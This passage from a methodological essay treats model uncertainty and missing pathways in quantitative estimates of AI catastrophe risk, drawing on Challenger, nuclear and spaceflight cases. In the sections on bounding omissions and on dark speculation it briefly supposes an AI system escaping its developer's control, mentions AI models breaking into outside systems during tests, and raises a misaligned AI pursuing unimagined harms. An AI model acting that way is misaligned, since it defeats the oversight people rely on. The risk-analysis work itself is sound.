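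The argument for weighting models is that the weights can reflect evidence about them. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes the standard procedure. The analyst gives each model a prior weight, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that model, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose, in the invented example, that investigators study two attacks in which a group used an AI system, and find that AI supplied the missing skill both times. This finding has a probability of 1 under the two-event model and, if the two cases are independent, at most 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 under the three-event model. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.1 and 0.036, so the two-event model's weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.74. With the input ranges unchanged, the averaged upper limit rises to about 0.03. If AI had failed to supply the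 skill in either case, the two-event model's weight would have fallen to zero.

An analysis can also use other kinds of evidence. López Droguett and Mosleh (2014), in *Bayesian Treatment of Model Uncertainty for Partially Applicable Models*, treat each model as a source of information about the unknown quantity. Their method uses data on how well a model has performed in experiments, along with judgements about its credibility and how well it applies outside the conditions it was built for. They illustrate it with fire risk.

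Draper used real data to weight model structures in his analysis of the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would damage the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints. The forecast temperature was 31°F. They had data from 23 earlier flights with six joints each, but none had launched below 53°F. Before Draper's analysis, a team of statisticians had fitted a single curve to the data and used it to estimate the probability of erosion in a joint's primary O-ring at 31°F. Draper fitted six structures and gave them equal starting weights.

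| Structure | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Weight after using the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 0.97 | 0.282 |
| Logistic curve | 0.90 | 0.286 |
| Probit curve | 0.85 | 0.300 |
| Logistic curve, plus leak-test pressure | 0.88 | 0.064 |
| Logistic curve, plus temperature squared | 0.54 | 0.063 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The first five structures gave almost the same results at temperatures where the shuttle had flown, but their means at 31°F ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. The single-curve analysis gave a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1 for the probability of erosion. Averaging the six structures widened the interval to between 0.33 and 1. Both analyses implied an unacceptable risk, so the larger uncertainty did not weaken the case against launching.

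Some people involved in the launch decision favoured the structure in which temperature had no effect. The data reduced that structure's weight from about 0.17 to 0.005. An analyst who enveloped all six structures would still have had to include its mean of 0.05, and the low end of the resulting range would have made the launch look much more defensible.

Envelopes avoid the need to choose model weights without useful data. Kelly (2010), in *Impact of Uncertainty on Calculations for Recovery from Loss of Offsite Power*, remarks that prior weights can be hard to specify even for nuclear plants, where there are records to work from. For a whole AI catastrophe model, there may be no data to update the weights, in which case they remain the analyst's initial opinion. But an envelope still requires someone to judge which models to include, and the most extreme one sets the upper limit, however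 implausible it is.

The envelope seems the better default for comparing a catastrophe risk with a tolerance limit. The comparison depends on the upper bound, and an averaged upper bound can fall below the tolerance limit merely because someone gave a small weight to a model with a high risk estimate. Weights are easier to justify for a single step that researchers can test, such as whether AI supplies a skill.

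Whichever method analysts use, they have to choose the rival structures well. Draper recommends adding structures that are reasonably probable given the data and would lead to substantially different predictions. The first condition keeps improbable structures from inflating an envelope, and the second avoids the work of adding structures that would change little.

Neither averaging nor an envelope can account for a structure that nobody has proposed. In averaging, an omitted structure has a weight of zero, which no amount of data can raise. Spreading weight over every possible structure does not solve this. Draper notes that for ten yes-or-no observations, the space of possible models has more than 1,000 dimensions, far too many for ten data points to narrow down. Draper also considers reserving some probability for "other", but concludes that there is no solution to how much to reserve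 or where to put it.

### How much structure matters compared with parameters

In the shuttle analysis, differences between model structures accounted for about 30% of the variance in the final estimate, and uncertainty within each structure accounted for the rest. Differences between structures accounted for a larger share in Draper's other example, a forecast of oil prices.

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten economic models under 12 scenarios, each a set of assumptions about supply, demand and growth. Their report concentrated on a single "reference" scenario, under which the ten models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of about $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. According to one estimate that Draper cites, governments and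 companies had invested some $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

Draper redid the calculation with all 12 scenarios, giving the reference scenario a weight of 0.32 and the others between 0.04 and 0.08, and added an allowance for ordinary forecasting error. The mean rose to $46, with a 1st percentile of $14 and a 99th percentile of $187. Differences between models accounted for about 40% of the variance, differences between scenarios for about another 40%, and the assumed forecasting error for the remaining 20%.

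Draper rightly counts this as an improvement, because a price of $13 now looked unlikely rather than out of the question, and analysts could have done the same calculation in 1980. Including every model and scenario under consideration produced a range that reflected the uncertainty much better, but $13 was still below the 1st percentile.

Nuclear engineers have reported a far larger effect. El-Shanawany's *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis* summarises earlier case studies of a plant's auxiliary feedwater pumps, in which model uncertainty was orders of magnitude larger than parameter uncertainty. The model uncertainty was about the success criteria, the conditions a safety system must meet to count as having worked.

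A hypothetical plant has three pumps, and each fails independently with probability 0.01. If the plant needs only one working pump, it fails when all three pumps fail, which has probability 0.000001. If it needs two, it fails when at least two pumps fail, which has probability 0.000298. Changing the requirement from one pump to two raises the risk about 300-fold, while doubling each pump's failure probability under the original requirement raises it only eightfold.

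El-Shanawany (2012), in *Incorporating Success Criteria Uncertainty Into PSA*, proposes weighting the alternative structures, for example by 0.95 and 0.05. If the stricter criterion in the pump example gets the 0.05 weight, the averaged risk is about 0.000016, or 16 times the risk under the lenient criterion alone. El-Shanawany warns that nobody could do this for every part of a large model. Twenty parts with three possible structures each would give about 3.5 billion combinations, so analysts first have to pick out the uncertainties that could matter.

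In another nuclear case, model uncertainty had fairly little effect on the decision. Reinert (2005), in *Including model uncertainty in risk-informed decision-making*, a thesis with the same title as one of the studies El-Shanawany summarises, examined a proposed change to a plant's licensing basis. Reinert identified 20 events whose probabilities could affect the decision, four of which involved well-known model uncertainties. For three of those four, the probability would have had to be 100 to 10,000 times higher than the model assumed to affect the decision. But Reinert varied only the probabilities of events, and cautions that the method does not suit uncertainties that change the model's structure, such as success criteria. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against the pump result.

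Kelly's study allows a cleaner comparison because it reports both kinds of uncertainty for the same problem. Kelly used 14 records of how long a region's power grid took to recover from a failure, the longest about 6.5 hours, to estimate the probability that an outage would last more than 8 hours. Three standard curves gave mean probabilities of 0.0028, 0.012 and 0.023, so the choice of curve changed the estimate by up to a factor of eight. Parameter uncertainty was larger. For the curve with the lowest mean, the 90% interval ran from 0.00002 to 0.012, a 600-fold range. A weighted average of the three curves gave 0.015, with more than half of the weight on the most pessimistic curve, the only one that could comfortably reproduce the longest outage.

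The effect of structure also depended on the quantity being estimated. The three curves differed widely on long outages, but when Kelly put them into a fuller calculation that included the failure of a backup diesel generator, the mean estimates of the outcome of interest ranged only from 0.0004 to 0.0006.

These cases suggest that model structure is likely to matter when analysts extrapolate beyond their data, as with the shuttle, or disagree about what counts as failure, as with the pumps. They do not support a general rule that structure matters more than parameters. Estimates of AI catastrophe have both features, so structure is unlikely to be a minor issue there, although nobody has measured how much of the uncertainty comes from it.

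Nuclear analysts seldom put a number on model uncertainty. They usually try other assumptions and rely on "consensus models", according to *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The lecture recommends testing only plausible variations and checking whether they could change the decision. That is good advice for AI risk too, but the field has no consensus model for analysts to vary.

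### When models agree

The experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling largely agreed that the field should keep several models side by side. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons in their account of the workshop. First, different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear about the threshold, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that represents how each safeguard reduces the risk. Second, nobody knows the right structure, so comparing several imperfect models may be the most defensible approach.

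One argument for recalculating the bound under other model structures is that confidence in an estimate increases when models built on different assumptions give similar results. When the results diverge, the disagreement helps to identify which assumptions matter most. Researchers in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting combine models in this way. The comparison with weather forecasting is generous, because forecasters can check their models against the next day's weather, while AI catastrophe models have no comparable record for judging how much to trust each one.

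This argument depends mainly on the models resting on *different* assumptions. In another invented example, a risk is equally likely to be above or below the tolerance limit. A model's estimate falls below the limit with probability 0.9 if the risk is below it and 0.3 if the risk is above it. After one estimate below the limit, the probability that the risk is below it rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If a second model with the same error rates but independent errors also gives an estimate below the limit, the probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09) = 0.90. But if a shared assumption causes every error, the second model always gives the same result as the first, and the probability stays at 0.75.

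This kind of empty agreement is easy to produce. Suppose a third analyst splits the "defences fail" step of the running example into two: nobody detects the attack (0.2 to 0.5), and the response to it fails (0.5 to 0.8). Multiplying these gives 0.10 to 0.40, as before, so the whole model again gives 0.0001 to 0.008. This model and the original both assume independence and require a malicious group, so their agreement is no evidence for either assumption.

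The oil forecasts show the same problem in a real case. Ten leading models agreed reasonably well under the reference scenario, with an average of $39 and a standard deviation of $8. But they shared the scenario's assumptions about supply and demand, so their agreement was not evidence that those assumptions would hold. Using other scenarios did not fully solve this. The lowest forecasts came from a scenario that combined lower demand, a technological breakthrough and greater production capacity. Even there, the models averaged $29, more than twice the actual price, and their standard deviation was $5, the smallest of any scenario.

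AI risk models may be even less independent of one another. Jackson and colleagues recommend exploring shared components, such as common lists of attackers' steps, to save effort and make models easier to compare. They also discuss using language models in place of human experts, and acknowledge that the resulting estimates reflect the models' training data. Both practices help when experts are scarce, but if several teams use the same list of steps and get their probabilities from the same language model, they should expect similar answers whether or not those answers are right.

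Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on priorities may matter more than agreement on numbers. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but still rank the same safeguard as more useful. This standard is sensible for choosing safeguards and easier to meet, but shared assumptions can affect rankings too. If every model starts with a malicious group, every model will rank screening customers above containing the AI system, because none includes a step that containment could affect.

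An analyst should check which assumptions the models share before treating their agreement as evidence. Disagreement is often easier to use. In the running example, the upper limits of 0.008 and 0.04 differ only because of one assumption about whether AI always supplies the missing skill, and researchers can study that without waiting for a catastrophe.

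## Allowing for pathways missing from the model

Every structure tried so far in the running example starts with a malicious group. These models leave out catastrophes that an AI system could cause without one, so the envelope of their results does not cover that risk.

Widening the input ranges does not account for a missing pathway. If an analyst raised the chance that defences fail from 0.40 to 1, the upper limit would become 0.10 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.02 a year. An unlisted pathway with a probability of 0.03 a year would still put the total risk above that limit. Raising all three inputs to 1 would give an upper limit of 1, which is true of any probability and needs no model. Some limit in between might be high enough, but the analyst could not tell which from evidence about groups, skills and defences.

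### The leak term

The direct remedy is a leak term for all the unlisted causes, which SaferAI's team set to zero. To include one, start from the chance that nothing goes wrong. A year passes without a catastrophe only if the listed pathways do not produce one and the unlisted pathways do not either. If the two are independent, these chances multiply:

total risk = 1 − (1 − modelled risk) × (1 − leak)

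With a modelled risk of 0.008 and a leak of 0.001, the total is 1 − 0.992 × 0.999, or just under 0.009. For small probabilities, the result is almost the same as the sum of the two. An analyst who does not want to assume independence can use the sum as the upper limit.

Setting the total to the tolerance limit of 0.01 and solving for the leak gives 1 − 0.99/0.992, or about 0.002 a year. With the listed pathway at its upper limit of 0.008, the total therefore stays under the tolerance limit only if all the missing pathways together add less than that. A single missing pathway with a quarter of the listed pathway's upper-limit risk would use up that allowance. So would 20 missing pathways with a risk of 0.0001 each, the listed pathway's lower limit.

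If the analyst knows nothing about the leak (the probability of catastrophe through pathways missing from the model), the upper limit on the total risk is still 1, which is no help in deciding whether the risk is tolerable. To set a useful upper limit, the analyst needs some evidence about what the model leaves out.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

One possible source of evidence is how often careful arguments turn out to be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment does not really give the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability of a catastrophe if the assessment's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

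P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In one example, experts calculate a risk of one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe occurs, so the total risk is about a thousand times the experts' figure.

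In the running example, a 5% chance that the argument is unsound and a 5% risk if it is raise the upper limit from 0.008 to 0.95 × 0.008 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0101, just over the tolerance limit. This is an increase of only about a quarter, but the same allowance raises the lower limit 26-fold, from 0.0001 to about 0.0026. Ord and colleagues stress that possible error dominates when the stated risk is tiny and matters much less when it is already substantial.

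The second term covers more than a leak does. A leak adds missing pathways to a model that is otherwise right, but an unsound argument can also link its steps wrongly, and then the 0.008 has to be replaced rather than added to. An analyst who uses both corrections has to avoid counting the same omission twice. The 5% chance that the argument is unsound is also unsuitable for omissions the analyst already knows about. The running example openly leaves out every catastrophe without a malicious group, so it is certainly unsound as an argument about *total* risk. A figure like 5% makes sense only for the single pathway, or for a total that already includes the known omissions.

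Ord and colleagues suggest splitting P(A) into three parts: the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, and the chance that the calculations are correct. In predicting an asteroid's path, the theory might be Newton's laws, while the model includes choices such as whether to account for the gravity of other planets. In the running example, the calculation is one multiplication, so nearly all the doubt is about the theory and the model. Multiplying invented values of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.999 for the three parts would give a P(A) of about 0.95.

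They also collected evidence on how often people make mistakes in other technical work.

| Type of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.006% retracted; an estimated 0.1% to 1% if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals get |
| Drug doses in hospitals | About 1% to 2% wrong |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% flawed |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% with errors |

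The rates differ so much partly because they count different things. Many spreadsheet errors and rounding slips change nothing important, whereas journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody has noticed. None of the four rates measures how often a risk analysis leaves out a pathway, so they are much better evidence that errors are common than for any particular value of P(not A).

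Two of the historical cases are closer to the problem. One is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which American weapons designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model ignored the behaviour of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The model missed this pathway even though the science was well understood and the designers knew the stakes.

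The other case is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Some people feared the collider might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A key analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

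The safety argument was flawed because it relied partly on Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody would be around to observe an Earth that had not survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original limit. The case supports the claim that experts miss flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and an estimate of P(X given not A) has to allow for this.

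### Where the numbers come from

Ord and colleagues concede that P(X given not A) is the hardest part to estimate and that people have very little idea what value to give it. They instead start from an acceptable level of risk and calculate how low P(X given not A) would have to be. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Even if only one in 10,000 such safety arguments were seriously flawed, the risk of destroying the Earth given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They could find no good argument for a figure that low.

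The table applies the same approach to the running example. For each probability that the argument is unsound, it shows how high the risk would have to be in that case for the total to reach the tolerance limit.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk in that case that brings the total to 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.048 |
| 10% | 0.028 |
| 20% | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.012 |

Anyone who wants to call the risk tolerable has to defend values below these. This seems a fairer use of the formula than asserting 5% for two inputs and reporting a total of 0.0101.

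A sceptic can object that the method lets anyone produce an alarming total that crosses the limit by filling each blank with a modest-looking percentage and no evidence. Ord and colleagues answer a related worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to end in disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. That reply does not help with AI, because people can describe plausible mechanisms for catastrophe and disagree about how likely they are.

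*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and defends the use of rough numbers. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The essay also considers the objection that a large enough imagined harm could justify almost any precaution, however improbable the harm, and answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

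This is a good argument for using some number, but it doesn't help us choose between 5% and 1%. In the running example, that choice determines whether the total is below the limit. If the chance of an unsound argument is 1% and the risk in that case is still 5%, the total is 0.0084, which is comfortably below it.

Leaving the term out is no more neutral, since that amounts to setting it to zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses an extreme case, in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped assess the Large Hadron Collider's safety, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. A number that small is almost no guide to the real risk, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater.

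Another objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. This reply is weaker when the stated risk is 0.008. Someone who thinks the risk would be only 0.001 if the argument were unsound gets a total of 0.00765, slightly less than 0.008.

The correction shrinks if a second, independent argument supports the same limit. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments about the safety of any black holes it might produce, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. The first was that the black holes would decay. The second was that if they did not decay, they would also be unable to shed their electric charge, and the survival of other bodies in space would then show that they are harmless. The third was that even if this was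 wrong, the observed ages of dense stars ruled out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. In the running example, two independent arguments that are each unsound with probability 5% would both be unsound only 0.25% of the time, and the total would drop to about 0.0081. AI analysts would struggle to find a second argument this independent of the first because their models share so many assumptions.

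### Bounding the omissions that analysts know about

The nuclear guidance by Drouin and colleagues treats omissions differently depending on whether analysts know about them. If a plant's risk model leaves out a known hazard, the operator can extend the model, narrow the proposed change to the plant so that the hazard no longer matters, or try to show that the hazard is too small to affect the decision. Sometimes this can be shown without calculation, as with avalanches in a desert. Otherwise, the most cautious method is a bounding analysis.

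A bounding analysis combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible likelihood. For example, the analyst might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there, use the maximum frequency of fires, and ignore any protection from sprinklers. If the analyst uses the extreme for only one of the two and a milder pessimistic value for the other, the guidance classes the analysis as conservative rather than bounding.

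Two of the detailed rules would transfer well to AI. Analysts may not screen out a hazard just because the plant meets its design requirements. Similarly, an AI developer could not omit a pathway just because its system complies with company policy. Analysts must also consider each mode of operation separately, since a hazard that is harmless at full power may matter during a shutdown. An AI developer therefore could not omit a pathway just because safeguards block it in the public version, if staff use a less restricted version.

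The calculation is harder to transfer. Suppose an analyst wants to add a known pathway that the running example omits, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control without help from any malicious group. Using invented figures, the analyst puts the probability of a serious escape at no more than 0.02 a year and assumes that at most 5% of escapes become catastrophes. The added risk is then at most 0.001 a year, half of the 0.002 allowance.

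But the 5% figure depends on people stopping the other 95% of escapes. A bounding analysis in the nuclear sense would not assume that they do, so it would count every escape as a catastrophe and the added risk would be 0.02, twice the tolerance limit. The analyst has to choose between an upper bound too high to be useful and one that rests on a disputable assumption. Even 0.02 would be hard to defend after AI models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.

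Nuclear analysts can bound the worst case more easily because physical facts often limit it. For example, a fire in one room can destroy only what it can reach. The guidance also defines a credible outcome as one that relevant experts can believe and that has a sound technical basis. Relevant experts disagree about whether AI catastrophe meets that definition.

None of this works for unknown omissions, which the guidance leaves to safety margins and similar measures. The guidance does not give a value for the leak probability.

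### How much past analyses missed

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) tries to estimate a margin for such risks by comparing the risks that analysts of complex systems knew about with those that later came to light.

Their most detailed case is the space shuttle, for which they drew on earlier NASA work. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the agency's latest risk model, which incorporated 30 years of flight experience, to recalculate the risk of losing the crew and vehicle at earlier dates. Hamlin put the risk for the first flight at about 1 in 12. One early analysis had predicted between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, although another had predicted 1 in 35.

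Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from its two fatal accidents, Challenger and Columbia, by setting the probabilities of their causes (a solid rocket motor failure and debris strikes during ascent) to the values assessed at the end of the programme. This left roughly the risk that a thorough analyst could have found at the time. The actual risk was about five times this known risk just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, and about three times before the 87th.

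These ratios reflect known hazards that were underrated as well as missing pathways. Engineers had argued about the shuttle's O-rings the night before Challenger's launch, for example. But the method can count only hazards that eventually came to light, so it may miss others that never caused an accident.

Nuclear power gives a simpler comparison. In 1975, the first full-scale risk study of commercial reactors predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have since had three in about 15,000 reactor-years (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. Three Mile Island escalated mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the study had not included, and Chernobyl began with human errors outside the scope of the risk analyses of the day. Counting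 only Fukushima gives a rate of one in 15,000, which suggests that the 1975 study was fairly accurate for the pathways it included and that the excess came from pathways it had left out.

However, three events is a small sample. If the prediction of 1 in 20,000 had been right, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more core melts. The comparison also applies a study of American reactors to reactors worldwide, including a Soviet design.

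The worldwide record of space launches is larger, with 390 failures in 4,378 attempts between 1957 and 1999. The initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and about three times the known risk for the American Atlas. The two risks were roughly equal for Delta, because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches.

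Benjamin and colleagues used these cases to derive guidelines for how much to add to a new system's calculated risk. The last column applies their multiples to the running example.

| Conditions (abridged) | Missing risk as a multiple of known risk | Upper limit in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 0.008 |
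| Little time pressure, safety comes first, no significantly new technology | About 1 | 0.016 |
| Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety comes first | About 2 | 0.024 |
| Significant time pressure and new technology, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 0.04 |
| Extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety, and technology well beyond existing knowledge | Up to 9 | Up to 0.08 |

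The running example can tolerate a leak of 0.002, which is a multiple of 0.25. Only the first row meets that condition. No developer of advanced AI could claim to belong in that row, because each major release is a new system in important ways. Companies competing to release a new technology seem closer to the bottom two rows.

Neither 4 nor 9 is a measurement of the leak for AI. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that most of the data come from spaceflight. Their multiples also apply to the total known risk across many accident scenarios. The running example has only one pathway, so its missing share could be much larger. However, multiplying an upper limit is more pessimistic than multiplying a best estimate. The record gives a strong reason to reject a leak of zero, but only weak support for any particular value above it.

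A more basic difference is that rocket engineers could lose a rocket, learn why, and launch another, whereas nobody can plan to find the missing pathways to an AI catastrophe by going through several catastrophes first. In the rocket programmes, the total probability of failure typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers found and fixed each hidden fault once it had caused trouble. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after major events such as the two accidents.

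### Searching for missing pathways

The alternative is to look for missing pathways in advance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a permanent process for doing so. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Dark speculation aims to move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where analysts can estimate their risk.

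A US government programme for terrorism insurance already works in a similar way. It has given insurers a hypothetical attack and asked them only to estimate their losses from it. In the scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and a radioactive cloud drifts about 10 kilometres to the north-east.

Carpenter and colleagues would apply this to AI in repeated rounds. A team of writers produces a detailed scenario that sets out who does what, what the AI system contributes, and how one event leads to the next. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimates the scenario's yearly probability and the losses it would cause. An agency adds these figures to a running total, publishes the scenario and the estimates, and starts the next round.

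Keeping the two groups apart lets the writers be imaginative and the underwriters sceptical. A vivid story about the end of the world can seem more probable than it is, and underwriters with no stake in the story are free to give it a probability near zero. The scenarios can be useful even when the probability estimates are poor. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. Writing out the steps shows where somebody could intervene, for instance by monitoring laboratories after a suspicious query to the AI system.

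In the paper's formal model, each imagined scenario has a yearly rate λ and an average loss ξ, so its expected loss is λξ a year. The speculating team counts every imagined scenario in full. An analyst who does not speculate notices each one only with probability π, and so underestimates its expected loss by (1 − π)λξ on average. As an invented example, a scenario with a rate of 0.01 a year and an average loss of $50 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year, of which an analyst with π = 0.3 would miss $350 million on average.

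Carpenter and colleagues prove that this analyst also underestimates how much the losses could vary. If the analyst gradually improves at noticing risks, the advantage of speculating is greatest in the early rounds. They also derive a stopping rule, under which another round is worth running as long as its expected benefits, including better estimates and ideas for safeguards, at least cover the cost of the writing and underwriting.

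The main result follows almost directly from the assumption that one party sees every imagined scenario and the other sees a fraction, so it is less impressive than it looks. It also measures the analyst's error against the speculating team's estimate, not against the true risk. The model allows for underwriters who misjudge losses, but it assumes that their errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overprice or underprice events that have never happened, the bias would build up over further rounds. The claim that underwriters will restrain exaggerated stories also assumes that their errors get smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. Carpenter and colleagues have not tested the process on AI, and they suggest that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

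The estimate omits events that nobody has imagined, however many rounds take place. The paper acknowledges this and warns that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what remains.

In the running example, suppose the writers describe the escape of an AI system, and the underwriters put its risk between 0.0002 and 0.003 a year. The upper limit for the two listed pathways is then 1 − 0.992 × 0.997, or about 0.011, which is over the tolerance limit, so one round of speculation has changed the decision. If the underwriters had instead put the risk at no more than 0.001, the upper limit would be about 0.009, and the analyst would still need to show that the leak, meaning all other pathways, adds less than about 0.001. Speculation can show that an estimate was too low, but it cannot establish that the total risk is low enough without a separate limit on the leak.

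### When new scenarios become rare

One could try to get that limit from how often the process produces new pathways. If the first ten rounds produce eight new pathways and the next fifty produce only one, there may be little left to find. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical formula for this kind of problem, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of observations so far whose kind has appeared only once. If writers have produced 200 scenarios and four of them use a pathway that appears in no other, the chance that the next scenario will use a new pathway is about 4/200, or 2%.

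The 2% chance that a writer will think of something new is related to the leak, the chance that something unlisted will happen, only if writers think of pathways about as often as those pathways would occur. There is no reason to expect that. Carpenter and colleagues note that writers may favour events that resemble familiar ones or suit their own expertise. One pathway that hardly anyone thinks of could carry more risk than all 200 scenarios. Writers who have read the same reports, or who use the same language model, will also tend to run out of ideas at the same point.

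The set of possible pathways can also grow. A new AI capability may open a route that did not exist when work on the list began, so a list that was nearly complete one year may have large gaps the next. Carpenter and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a misaligned AI system might prefer harmful actions that humans have not yet imagined, which would make the missing pathways the most likely ones. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though secrecy would make it harder for teams to pool their work.

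The shuttle's record shows that a long period without a disaster can be misleading. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew, even though its actual risk was several times the known risk. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about one in eight, so the run was lucky but not extraordinary.

A better check would be to write the list first and then compare it with what happens. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for risk estimates in general, which is to test any predictions a model makes about smaller, more common accidents. If, hypothetically, 40 serious but non-catastrophic AI incidents occurred in a year and ten followed unlisted pathways, the missing pathways would have produced a third as many incidents as the listed ones. If the same ratio held for catastrophes, the leak in the running example would be about 0.0027, and the total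 would be just over the tolerance limit. Small incidents may well follow different pathways from catastrophes, so the ratio might not carry over, but this test at least uses events that the list's writers did not choose.

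## Measuring a model's error against observations

Incident records can reveal gaps in a list of pathways, but a model can list every pathway and still give the wrong numbers. Engineers measure that kind of error by comparing the model's predictions with test results, which they call validation, and then add the difference to the prediction. Nobody can validate a prediction of an AI catastrophe directly, but researchers can test some of the steps, such as whether an AI system supplies a missing skill.

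Engineers can also use test results to correct the model, a process called calibration. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models*, Kersting and Kohler (2020) calibrated two computer models of a suspension system similar to an aircraft's landing gear. The models had given quite different predictions of how far the system would compress when dropped. After calibration with the same ten drop tests, their predictions were almost identical and closer to the real results.

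Those predictions covered the same range of drop heights as the tests. Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016), in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, warn that calibration often causes trouble when engineers apply a model outside the conditions for which they have data. They prefer to leave the model uncalibrated and use all the data to measure its error. Engineers can compromise by calibrating with part of the data and measuring the error with the rest, or by adding a discrepancy term to the calibrated model, as the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed. Using the same results to calibrate a model and to measure its error is a mistake, because a model tuned to a set of results will match them fairly well even if its structure is wrong.

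The analyst first calculates the p-box from the uncertain inputs, then moves its edges outwards by the measured error. Keeping the two steps separate shows decision-makers why a range is wide. More data on the inputs would narrow the original box, but only a better model, or more tests of the existing one, would reduce the width added for model error.

### The area between two curves

A standard statistical test checks whether the data are consistent with the model, then accepts or rejects it. Ling and Mahadevan (2012), in *Quantitative model validation techniques*, point out that almost no model is exactly right, so with enough data the test will reject nearly all of them. A model that passes may still be wrong. To add the error to a prediction, an analyst needs to know its size, which an accept-or-reject result does not give.

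The area validation metric does give a size. It is the area between the model's predicted cumulative distribution, F, and the observed one, S:

d = ∫ |F(y) − S(y)| dy

With n test results, the observed curve is a staircase that rises by 1/n at each result. The height of the graph is a probability, which has no units, so the area between the two curves has the same units as the horizontal axis. For example, an error in predicted stress is measured in pounds per square inch. The area is zero only if the curves coincide.

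In an invented example, a team predicts the share of unskilled volunteers who will complete each of three laboratory tasks with help from an AI system. The predictions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the observed shares are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The table divides the area between the two curves into strips.

| Success rate | Height of predicted curve | Height of observed curve | Area of strip |
|---|---|---|---|
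| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.067 |

The strips add up to 0.2. When there are as many predictions as results, sorting both lists and averaging the differences between matching entries gives the same answer, here (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2.

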